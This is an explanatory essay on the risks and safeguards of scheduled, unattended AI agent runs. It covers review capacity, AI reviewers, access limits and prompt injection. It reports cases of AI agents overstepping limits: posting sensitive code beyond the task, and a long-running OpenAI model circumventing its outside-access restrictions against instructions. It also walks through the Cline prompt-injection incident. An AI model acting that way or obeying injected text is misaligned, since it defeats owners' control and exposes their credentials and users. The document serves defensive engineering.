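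She can also make many of the decisions before the run. The reasons Anthropic found for Claude stopping in interactive sessions are a useful checklist, though each reason's share of the stops may differ for routines.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What a routine's owner can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | State a preference, or ask for one draft with the alternative described |
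| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Give the agent access to the logs and tests |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Do a trial run and add the missing instructions |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Check every connection in the trial run |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Limit the run to drafts, or add an ask rule and accept the wait |

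For the decisions that remain, Bainbridge usefully distinguishes processes that an operator can shut down simply and cheaply from those, like an aircraft in flight, that someone must first stabilise. The straightforward solution for the first kind is automatic shutdown. A routine that drafts bug fixes belongs here, because abandoning a draft loses one night's work and leaves the shared code unchanged. A routine that moves customer records between databases may not, since stopping halfway could leave some records in both places and others in neither. Its prompt should tell the agent to settle every open question before moving the first record, while it can still stop without duplicating or losing any.

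Waiting for an answer is best when the answer will still be useful in the morning and nothing else depends on the run. It works badly for frequent routines, because one unanswered prompt can hold up all the later runs, as it did in Marcus's test. The situation can also change overnight, so an action that was sensible at 2 a.m. may be wrong by the time someone approves it at 9 a.m.

If the agent abandons the task, the owner needs to know. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", but a run that gives up and appears in the history as "Succeeded" hides the failure. The prompt can include an instruction to send a short message with the question the agent couldn't answer and the work it left undone. The agent should make its guesses just as visible. If it decides that the payment test is out of date and deletes it, the pull request should begin by stating that assumption,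 because otherwise the reviewer may see only that all the remaining tests pass.

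## Checking the work after the run

The reviewer who opens that pull request in the morning judges a finished result instead of allowing or refusing each step. This works only if the result is still pending when she gets to it and she has time to examine it properly.

### What a later check can still undo

A draft or pull request does not take effect until someone accepts it, but a sent message or a changed record takes effect at once. When work is checked after the run, an action counts as *reversible* if whoever finds a mistake can still restore the earlier state, with reasonable effort and expense, before the mistake does harm. Otherwise it is *irreversible*.

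*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines reversibility more formally, calling an action reversible if another action exactly cancels it. Creating a branch is reversible because deleting the branch cancels it, but sending an email is not, because a correction only adds a second message to the one the customer has already read.

Changed records are harder to classify. If an agent overwrites a customer's address, someone can restore the old one only if a copy exists, and a parcel may already have gone to the wrong house. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found in experiments with files, Git, a small database and web browsers that recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since.

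They also sorted 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility. On recorded runs, a guard based on these levels asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one. A rule that only separated reading from writing asked in 18 of the 29. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The ratings are still drafts, and of the 148 ratings that an AI-assisted reviewer approved, only 75 matched theirs.

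An owner can often make an irreversible action reversible by adding a waiting stage. The agent can save its emails as drafts or put changes to records in a queue, but somebody then has to review them.

### How much can reviewers read?

If a routine drafts 20 fixes a night and a careful review of each takes 15 minutes, the team needs five hours of reviewing every day. An engineer with one free hour can review four drafts carefully or spend three minutes on each of the 20.

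Holding drafts for review adds little if the team accepts most of them unread. If a share *e* of the drafts are wrong, a reviewer reads a share *s* of all drafts, and she catches a share *d* of the wrong ones she reads, then *e*(1 − *sd*) of all drafts are wrong and get through, assuming the team accepts the rest unread. With invented figures of 5% for *e* and 75% for *d*, 1.25% of all drafts are wrong and get through if she reads everything, and 4.25% if she reads a fifth.

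*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this pressure at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that growth may have causes other than AI, and the researchers' main estimate for AI use alone is 1.46 times.

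The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing was only 1.5 times as high as before. The company coped mainly by giving more of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
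| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32% and the total volume about tripled. People approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after.

The researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. If hurried reviewers had let through many more plainly broken changes, reverts should have risen, so this is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

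The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that the reviews were as good as before. A reviewer who approves everything would also produce a high merge rate. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Undiscovered security holes therefore don't cause reverts, and neither does working code that nobody on the team understands. Bug fixes per developer also rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall rose to 1.8 times. He et al. had no issue-tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

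Reviewers at the company also had an easier job than reviewers on a team that relies on routines. The company's developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code interactively, so someone had often corrected the work before a reviewer saw it.

### Pull requests from agents in public projects

Public repositories allow a wider comparison because agents there work alongside people. The usual measures are whether a project accepts the work, how long that takes, and what happens to the code afterwards.

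Projects often accept agents' pull requests less readily than human ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research which found that developers' pull requests made with Claude Code were merged less often than the same people's own work in the same projects. A lower merge rate doesn't always mean that reviewers found the code worse. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines performance fixes in five repositories, where 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones were merged. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and after approval the merge rates were almost the same, at 95% and 96%. Much of the remaining gap came from people merging their own work without approval. In one repository, human authors merged 136 of 145 unapproved pull requests themselves.

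A fast merge also doesn't show whether anyone checked the work. In 391 Java repositories, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found a median time to merge of 0.6 hours for pull requests made with agents and 9.7 hours for the others. The person who started the agent may have checked the work before opening the pull request, or nobody may have checked it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61% of agents' pull requests. But in repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. The paper's counts also imply that a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests in those repositories and 31% of the human ones. Whether a person reviews a change therefore seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote it. About a quarter of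 the human comments on agents' work, though, were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human work.

Review of agents' work has also become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that went unreviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of 14%. Among projects that skipped some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping review of test changes is risky, as the deleted payment test illustrates.

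Studies of later defects disagree. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that repaired a specific fault in an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests. About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent that wrote the original, so some fixes may also have been merged without much human attention.

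*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often projects reverted pull requests within 90 days and found that the rate varied more between agents than between agents and people. Projects reverted 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of those from people and 14.5% of those from Devin, an agent designed to work autonomously. The other three agents had rates that were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Users choose which agent gets which job, so Codex may have had easier ones.

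Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such results depend on the method. They analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways, measuring how long each line lasted before it was changed. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. When the analysis treated every line as independent, Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories. That assumption exaggerates the evidence because one commit can rewrite hundreds of lines. When the analysis allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

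The public evidence therefore doesn't show that agents' merged code is generally worse or better than people's. Most of it comes from 2025, when the agents were weaker, and the datasets record which agent made each pull request but not what started the run. A team that wants to know how well its routine's changes last will have to track them itself.

### Finished work that failed expert review

A reviewer with no tests to run has to rely on her own expertise, and an experiment with AI research shows how much she may need.

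In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

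The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. People patched a fault in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents started with sensible hypotheses but abandoned them after tests on small or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

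The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. Someone who checked only that the code ran and the numbers matched could have approved both papers. The reviewers had worked on the same questions for months and could clearly see that the experiments didn't support the conclusions, so they rejected both. A manager who receives a weekly research summary from a routine seldom knows the subject that well.

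The reviewers judged only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had their own preferred answers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, so the failures are less likely to be a quirk of one model, though newer models may do better. The result also concerns open-ended research, which needs much more judgement than a routine that labels bug reports.

Each agent could also get AI reviews of its drafts. Its own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews identified many of the faults the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewing tool. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

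### Can a second AI do the checking?

An AI reviewer can work at any hour without getting tired, and it is quite good at finding familiar mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which Claude found all five ordinary bugs in every run. For bugs that broke a rule specific to the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was and which model reviewed the code.

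*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that agents reviewing code opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified it in 75%. The agents rarely ran the code, and they sometimes trusted the author too much. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Such trust is a particular problem for routines, because the agent that made the mistake also writes the description.

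Other tests are less encouraging. According to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about a third of known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were could easily think it was catching most of the bugs.

A reviewer also has to accept good work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them correct and half wrong. The lenient models, which included all four Claude models tested, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. The strict models, all from OpenAI, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. If 10 changes in 100 are wrong, a lenient reviewer would accept about eight or nine of them, while a strict one would block between 37 and 52 good changes. The reviewers had limited information, so a team that supplies a fuller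 specification may get better results.

Two similar models may also share errors. If both were trained on much the same text, the reviewer may misread a requirement the same way the writer did. Suppose 10% of changes are wrong and the reviewer misses 20% of errors in general. If its misses were unrelated to the writer's mistakes, 2% of all changes would be wrong and still pass review. If it misses 70% of the errors this writer makes, 7% would.

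These percentages are invented, but researchers have measured how much models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but become less useful for checking one another's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

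Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect, because they can share the same criticisms and mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers of scientific papers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers. In an extreme case described in *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including some told to find objections, endorsed a claimed security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, but one practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

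Having a different company's model review the work is a natural remedy, but the reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compared four pairings of writer and reviewer models by counting how many failing drafts each review repaired and how many working ones it broke.

| Writer | Reviewer | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
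| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Claude wrote better drafts than Codex, and having Codex review them made them worse on balance. Having Claude review Codex's drafts helped only slightly more than having Codex review its own.

AI review is more useful as an aid to a human reviewer than as the final decision. Its comments can be worth reading even when it passes a change. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 163 reviews described a specific concern about how the code worked but still passed the patch. Running the code gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the opinion of the model that wrote it or the model that reviewed it.

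### Who answers for a run?

According to Anthropic, anything a cloud scheduled task does through its owner's accounts appears under the owner's name. Commits carry her GitHub identity, and Slack messages come from her linked account. If the task posts "the release looks fine" at 2:40 a.m. while she is asleep, a colleague may assume she checked the release herself.

The vendors' terms also tend to make the user responsible. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found this across several coding tools. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), GitHub's terms of April 2026 require individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it, while the enterprise documents it examined contain no such duty. A routine that acts on its output immediately leaves no time for that review. (A company's liability for what a bot tells its customers is a separate question.)

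An *audit log*, a record used to reconstruct who did what, has to distinguish the routine's actions from its owner's. After a mistake, the account name alone doesn't show which of them made the change. For each action, the log should also give the run, the trigger, the prompt version, the model, and anyone who approved the step.

Anthropic's run transcripts contain much of this, but they make a poor audit log by themselves. Scheduled tasks belong to one person's account and aren't shared with teammates, so a colleague investigating a fault while the owner is on holiday may be unable to open the run. The owner can also delete the session. A company that may need the record should keep a copy that neither the owner nor the agent can change. If the outside service allows it, giving the routine its own account makes its actions easier to recognise, but the company should also record who is responsible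 for that account.

Undisclosed agent work is already common in public code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) identified 27,842 "silent" pull requests, which don't disclose an agent's involvement. Overall, projects merged 87.4% of them, compared with 78.9% of human pull requests. Within the same repositories, though, the merge rate for silent pull requests was four percentage points lower than for human ones.

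### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 12 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act require logging and human oversight, but only for *high-risk* systems. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it worked and identify risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

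Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an unattended run isn't automatically unlawful. But if a high-risk system's decisions take effect at once and nobody can intervene, a review the next morning would probably not be enough.

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

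Ordinary coding and support routines will usually fall outside both groups, because the listed uses don't include tasks like drafting a bug fix or telling a customer where her parcel is. A routine's purpose can change its classification, but running on a schedule doesn't. A support routine that assesses whether a customer is creditworthy would probably count as high-risk, and so would a coding routine that scores each developer's pull requests for her performance review.

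## What a routine can reach and whose instructions it follows

A support routine can assess a customer's creditworthiness only if someone has given it access to the customer's financial records. In a live session, the user can decide on such access when the agent needs it. A routine's owner has to decide before the first run, when she can only guess what the agent will try to do, and her decision applies to every run until she changes it.

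### Limits to set before the first run

The owner of a cloud scheduled task first selects its repositories. Anthropic sends the run's GitHub traffic through a proxy, a server that checks requests and passes them on. The proxy refuses GitHub API requests for any repository she hasn't attached. If she attaches only the shop's website, the agent can't use the API to read the company's private payroll code, even though her own GitHub account has access to it.

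The proxy doesn't limit which branches a run can update, and the `claude/` prefix is only a default that the prompt can override. To enforce a limit, the owner needs branch protection rules on GitHub, which block direct changes to the branches she chooses. But the run uses her GitHub access, so a rule she can bypass as an administrator won't stop her routine.

Network access has three levels: none, limited and full. New environments start at the limited level, with a default list of more than 100 permitted hosts. Some entries cover whole cloud platforms where anyone can rent space, so the list reduces the ways data could leave but doesn't eliminate them. GitHub traffic, connector traffic and requests to any service for which the owner has stored a key as a network secret bypass the list, and can get through even when access is set to "none".

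Vendors set different defaults for internet access. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the setup script for a Codex cloud task has full internet access, but the agent has none unless the user turns it on. Cursor gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets users restrict it.

Keys and passwords need more care, because a run may be able to read them as well as use them. If a key is stored in an ordinary environment variable, any command that Claude runs can read it, and so can anyone else who uses the environment. Anthropic therefore offers *network secrets*, which are keys that its proxy adds to a request after the request leaves the run's machine. The agent never sees these keys, so it can't reveal them.

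Hiding a key from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) notes that, with a similar feature, a misled agent could still misuse a tool within its permissions. An agent using a hidden key to issue refunds can still issue the wrong one. A network secret also works in every session that uses the environment, whoever started it. If a billing routine and a labelling routine share an environment, the labelling routine can use the billing key, so the two should have separate environments.

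Connectors are the easiest limit to overlook, because Anthropic includes all of them in a new task by default. If the owner has connected her email, Slack and the company's documents for her daily work, a new routine that labels bug reports starts with access to all three. If she removes them, the agent can't use them to search her mail, copy a private document into a public comment or write to a customer in her name, whatever it reads or decides during the run. It can still mislabel a bug report, because removing connectors prevents only the actions that depend on them.

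### Least privilege for a routine that labels issues

*Least privilege* means granting only the access a task needs. For example, a routine that labels new issues in one public GitHub repository needs very little access.

| | What it needs | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Read access to the one whose issues it labels | Any other repository |
| Branches | Nothing | Permission to push or merge changes |
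| Issues | Permission to read them and add labels from a fixed list | Permission to edit, close or comment on them |
| Commands | Nothing | A shell |
| Network | A connection to GitHub | The rest of the internet |
| Keys | Permission to add labels | Publishing tokens and database passwords |
| Connectors | None | Email, chat and documents |

Anthropic's settings for repositories, network access and connectors aren't detailed enough to enforce everything in this table. Once the owner attaches the repository, a run can also post comments and push branches.

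GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on a schedule or after an event in a repository, comes closer. The developer writes one text file with the prompt, the trigger, the permissions and a list of permitted outputs. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the design assumes an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent has read-only access to GitHub, and the system holds any changes the agent requests until the agent has finished. Ordinary programs then check whether the developer allowed that kind of change, limit the number of changes, and remove secrets and other unwanted content. A separate job makes the approved changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes this arrangement as providing least privilege.

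*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real workflow that runs when someone assigns an issue to Copilot. It checks for a particular label and adds two more. The prompt tells the agent not to comment, and the permitted outputs include adding up to three labels but not commenting. The file also grants general permission to write to issues, which looks broader than necessary if a separate job adds the labels.

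Tight limits sometimes block useful work. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) describes a weekly workflow in a Microsoft Azure repository that reads reviewers' comments on merged pull requests and proposes additions to the repository's instructions for Copilot. In August 2026 it examined 49 pull requests and drafted new rules, but the repository's settings prevented it from opening a pull request. It saved the proposal as a branch and an issue instead, and a maintainer refined and merged the changes. The limit created some extra work for the maintainer, but the settings enforced it whether or not the agent followed its prompt.

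### Three sources of text

Access settings determine what an agent can do, but what it tries to do depends on text from three sources. The owner writes the saved prompt. The trigger may add material such as an alert or a new issue. The agent reads more during the run, including code, comments, error logs and web pages.

The owner of a routine that runs when someone opens an issue might write, "Label each new issue by the part of the program it concerns." The issue may come from a stranger, and to find the right label, the agent might open a log that the stranger attached. The agent needs the instruction, the issue and the log to do the task, but only the owner should be able to set the task.

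Claude also loads instruction files from the repository, so a colleague who can change those files can influence the routine without opening its settings. Text from one run can also become an instruction in later runs. The Azure workflow turns reviewers' comments into proposed instructions, and Khelifi and colleagues describe a similar process in the repository for Microsoft's .NET software. After maintainers there rejected an agent's change to a cryptography test, a feedback workflow proposed a rule that sends such cases to the people responsible for that code. In both repositories, a person reviewed the proposal and could reject it before it took effect.

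### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This can happen because the assignment and the material both reach the model as text, and the model has to judge which parts to obey. A customer's complaint and an attacker's order can appear in the same paragraph. GitHub warns that malicious web pages or issues can trick agents into leaking sensitive information.

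A routine that accepts text from outsiders is more exposed to prompt injection than a session with its user present. In a live session, the user usually chooses what the agent reads and may notice if it does something they didn't ask for. If a routine runs on every new issue, outsiders decide when it runs and supply part of what it reads. Cursor says its foreground agent needs the user's approval for each terminal command, while its cloud agents run every command automatically, which it warns gives prompt injection more opportunity to steal code. The user's presence is only a partial defence, because Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command.

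Outsiders can also keep trying. If a hostile message has probability *q* of misleading the agent and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* messages succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* were 1%, for example, 200 messages would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real attempts won't be independent, but resistance that sounds good for a single message may still be inadequate for a routine that anyone can start. By contrast, an agent with no access to email can't be made to send any, however many hostile messages it receives.

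### Labelling outside text, and the limits of consent

Anthropic's main defence against hostile text sent with a trigger is to label that text as untrusted data. Anthropic explains that anyone who obtains the routine's token can send text, and the label stops that text from arriving as if the owner had written it.

The label helps Claude tell the sources apart, but it doesn't prevent Claude from following a hostile instruction. Its value also depends on the saved prompt, which can direct Claude to act on the text. A prompt such as "Investigate the alert in the payload" lets Claude use the alert as information, but "Do whatever the alert asks" gives the sender much of the owner's authority and largely defeats the purpose of the label.

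The saved prompt also has limited authority, because it can't count as consent during a run. The trigger shows only that an authorised session on the owner's account stored the prompt earlier. Suppose the owner wrote in March that the agent could delete any issue that looked like spam, and in June it is about to delete 300. She agreed to a general rule, but she has never seen those 300 issues. If the deletion needs live approval, the March prompt can't supply it, so the action has to go through auto mode's classifier or wait for someone to answer a permission prompt.

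Few developers include defences against prompt injection in the instructions they write for agents. Khelifi and colleagues collected 1,248 GitHub workflow files from 276 repositories and classified the instructions in a sample of 294. More than 93% included constraints on the agent's work, but only 9.4% explicitly addressed prompt injection. The others may still have been protected by the settings at the top of the file, such as permissions and permitted outputs, which the researchers did not classify. Those settings are a stronger defence than a sentence in the prompt, which depends on the model that an attacker is trying to mislead.

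### The Cline incident

Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, added a workflow in December 2025 in which Claude analysed every new issue in its public repository. In the company's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run shell commands. Its GitHub permissions only let it read the repository and write to issues. But Cline hadn't fully isolated the workflow from its nightly release job, which had access to the credentials for publishing its software, so an outsider who misled the agent could then reach those credentials.

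Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the service developers use to install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed the OpenClaw agent on users' computers without their consent.

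The version remained available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads, though some may have been by automated systems or repeat installations. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the incident didn't affect Cline's code editor extensions. Cline describes OpenClaw as legitimate software and found no sign that anyone had accessed user data. The harm was therefore fairly small, but an attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

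How the unknown person got the token is less certain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* attributes the theft to prompt injection but qualifies this with "reportedly". Cline's account explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through the agent but gives no evidence that this one did.

Cline released a clean version and revoked the token the same day. It also removed its AI triage workflows and decided to give any future ones read-only access and no shell. It isolated the jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific run. Staff now test whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a dashboard, which had shown no active tokens when one was still active.

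None of these repairs relies on a better prompt. The agent had no direct permission to publish software, so a review of its GitHub permissions alone could have missed the danger. The owner of a labelling routine also has to check what else can reach the machine it runs on and whether the routine needs a shell. People made the incident worse by leaving Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks and then deleting the wrong token.

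### Going beyond the task without an attacker

An agent can exceed its authority even if nobody tries to mislead it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the boundary of an agent's authority by the data and tools it may use, the scope of its task and how long its permission lasts. Access settings cover the data and tools fairly well. Scope is harder to cover, because an agent with permission to edit issues could close old ones when its task was only to label new ones. Duration is a problem if the agent leaves a program running after its task has ended.

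*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens, using 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. The researchers left such actions technically possible to see whether the agents would hold back.

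Across 24 combinations of model, agent software and reasoning effort, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to malicious text (17.6%), so a routine needs limits even if it never reads text from strangers.

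These figures probably overstate the rate in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations where agents had already gone wrong. Agents that consulted the user before completing a task exceeded their authority less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. Asking may not be the cause, since agents that ask questions may also be more careful in other ways. If asking does help, an unattended run loses some of that benefit whenever nobody is available to answer.

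OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a more serious example from its staff's use of a model designed to work for very long periods. The model had been told to post its test results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asks participants to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour of trying it got around the restrictions on its outside access. It had given a document it read during the run priority over its user, even though nobody had planted hostile text. OpenAI quickly closed the model's pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

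OpenAI paused internal access after this and similar incidents. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that examines a run as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI later tightened network restrictions and reduced standing privileges (permissions that remain in force between tasks).

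The disclosure is good evidence that long unattended work creates problems that shorter tests can miss. A model that runs for hours can keep trying after a refusal and combine steps that each look harmless, so checking each action on its own may not be enough. Access limits matter just as much in long runs, but the owner can't assume that a persistent and capable model will stay within them.

OpenAI's account is much weaker evidence about a nightly job that labels a few issues and finishes in minutes. OpenAI was using a different kind of model on open-ended problems, and it published no failure rate even for those. A short job gives the agent less time to look for a way around a restriction, and a simple task gives it less reason to. Zhang and colleagues' results are a better reason for caution here, because the agents in their study exceeded their authority on ordinary office and programming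 tasks. If the routine can only add labels, though, its owner can remove any wrong ones in the morning.

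## Answering customer-support tickets on a schedule

Customer support is a hard test for unattended work because the owner can't take back a wrong answer to a customer the way she can remove a wrong label in the morning. A *ticket* consists of a customer's request and the messages that follow it, and stays open until someone closes it. In Anthropic's own example of a scheduled support task, the agent reads requests in a Slack channel and creates issues in Linear, a work tracker, but does not reply to the customer.

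The routine described here also writes to customers. Suppose an online shop has 200 tickets waiting when the run starts at 2 a.m.

### Seven steps and their errors

| Step | A likely error | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the tickets opened since the last run | Last night's run failed, so its tickets fall outside the period | Select every ticket that still needs a reply, and compare the number with the ticket system's own count |
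| Sort them by subject | A question about a parcel ends with "and you charged me twice", but the agent files it under delivery | A script searches all tickets for words such as "charged" and "fraud" and sends the matches to a person |
| Find the governing policy | The agent uses last year's returns policy | The agent must quote the passage it relied on, and a script looks for that passage in the current policy |
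| Draft a reply | The draft promises that a refund went out yesterday when none did | A separate program compares the claim with the payment records |
| Send the reply or hold it | The customer adds a message at 2:15, and the reply sent at 2:20 ignores it | The sending program confirms that the ticket hasn't changed since the agent read it |
| Record what was done | The routine marks a ticket as answered although the email bounced | A script compares the answered tickets with the mail service's delivery log |
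| Pass the rest to a person | The tickets sit in a queue that nobody reads | A named employee gets an alert when a ticket has waited there too long |

Working through the tickets in one batch makes it easier to detect a problem that many customers share. If thirty customers report the same problem on one night, the routine can group their tickets and hold them all, because the cause is probably a fault that no policy covers. A bot that answers each message as it arrives would need to keep a separate count of similar reports to detect the pattern.

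Past staff replies are a risky source for the policy step. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent that T-Tech built to answer questions about its referral programme. In the study, an AI checker compared 8,680 factual claims from past staff replies with the documents and customer records available to the agent, and could fully verify only 74.8% of them. Many of the others may well have been true, since staff could see records that the agent couldn't. But an agent that learns to write "your bonus will arrive on Friday" from such replies will state things it can't verify.

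Finding the right passage doesn't guarantee a correct draft, either. When Stoianov and colleagues gave their best agent the correct passages instead of its search results, the share of answers flagged as unsupported, distorted or against the rules fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. Asking another model, GPT-5.5, to check its own drafts lowered its rate from 17.5% to 15.8%. Important claims therefore need the separate check against the shop's records.

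Developers at the bank Nubank reduced the number of choices the agent makes. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how they turned the written procedures for staff into ordered steps. For a missing bank card, the agent looks up the tracking data, compares it with the expected delivery date, asks questions that depend on the type of address and, if necessary, offers a new card. When a task always needs two lookups, the developers combine them into one tool so that the model can't skip one. The agent may confirm an action only after the tool reports that it succeeded, which addresses the imaginary refund in the table.

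The agent can propose a category for each ticket, and an ordinary program can decide whether replies in that category may be sent. The agent then needs no tool for sending email or issuing refunds, which limits the harm if a customer tries prompt injection. T-Tech's agent had seven tools, all read-only.

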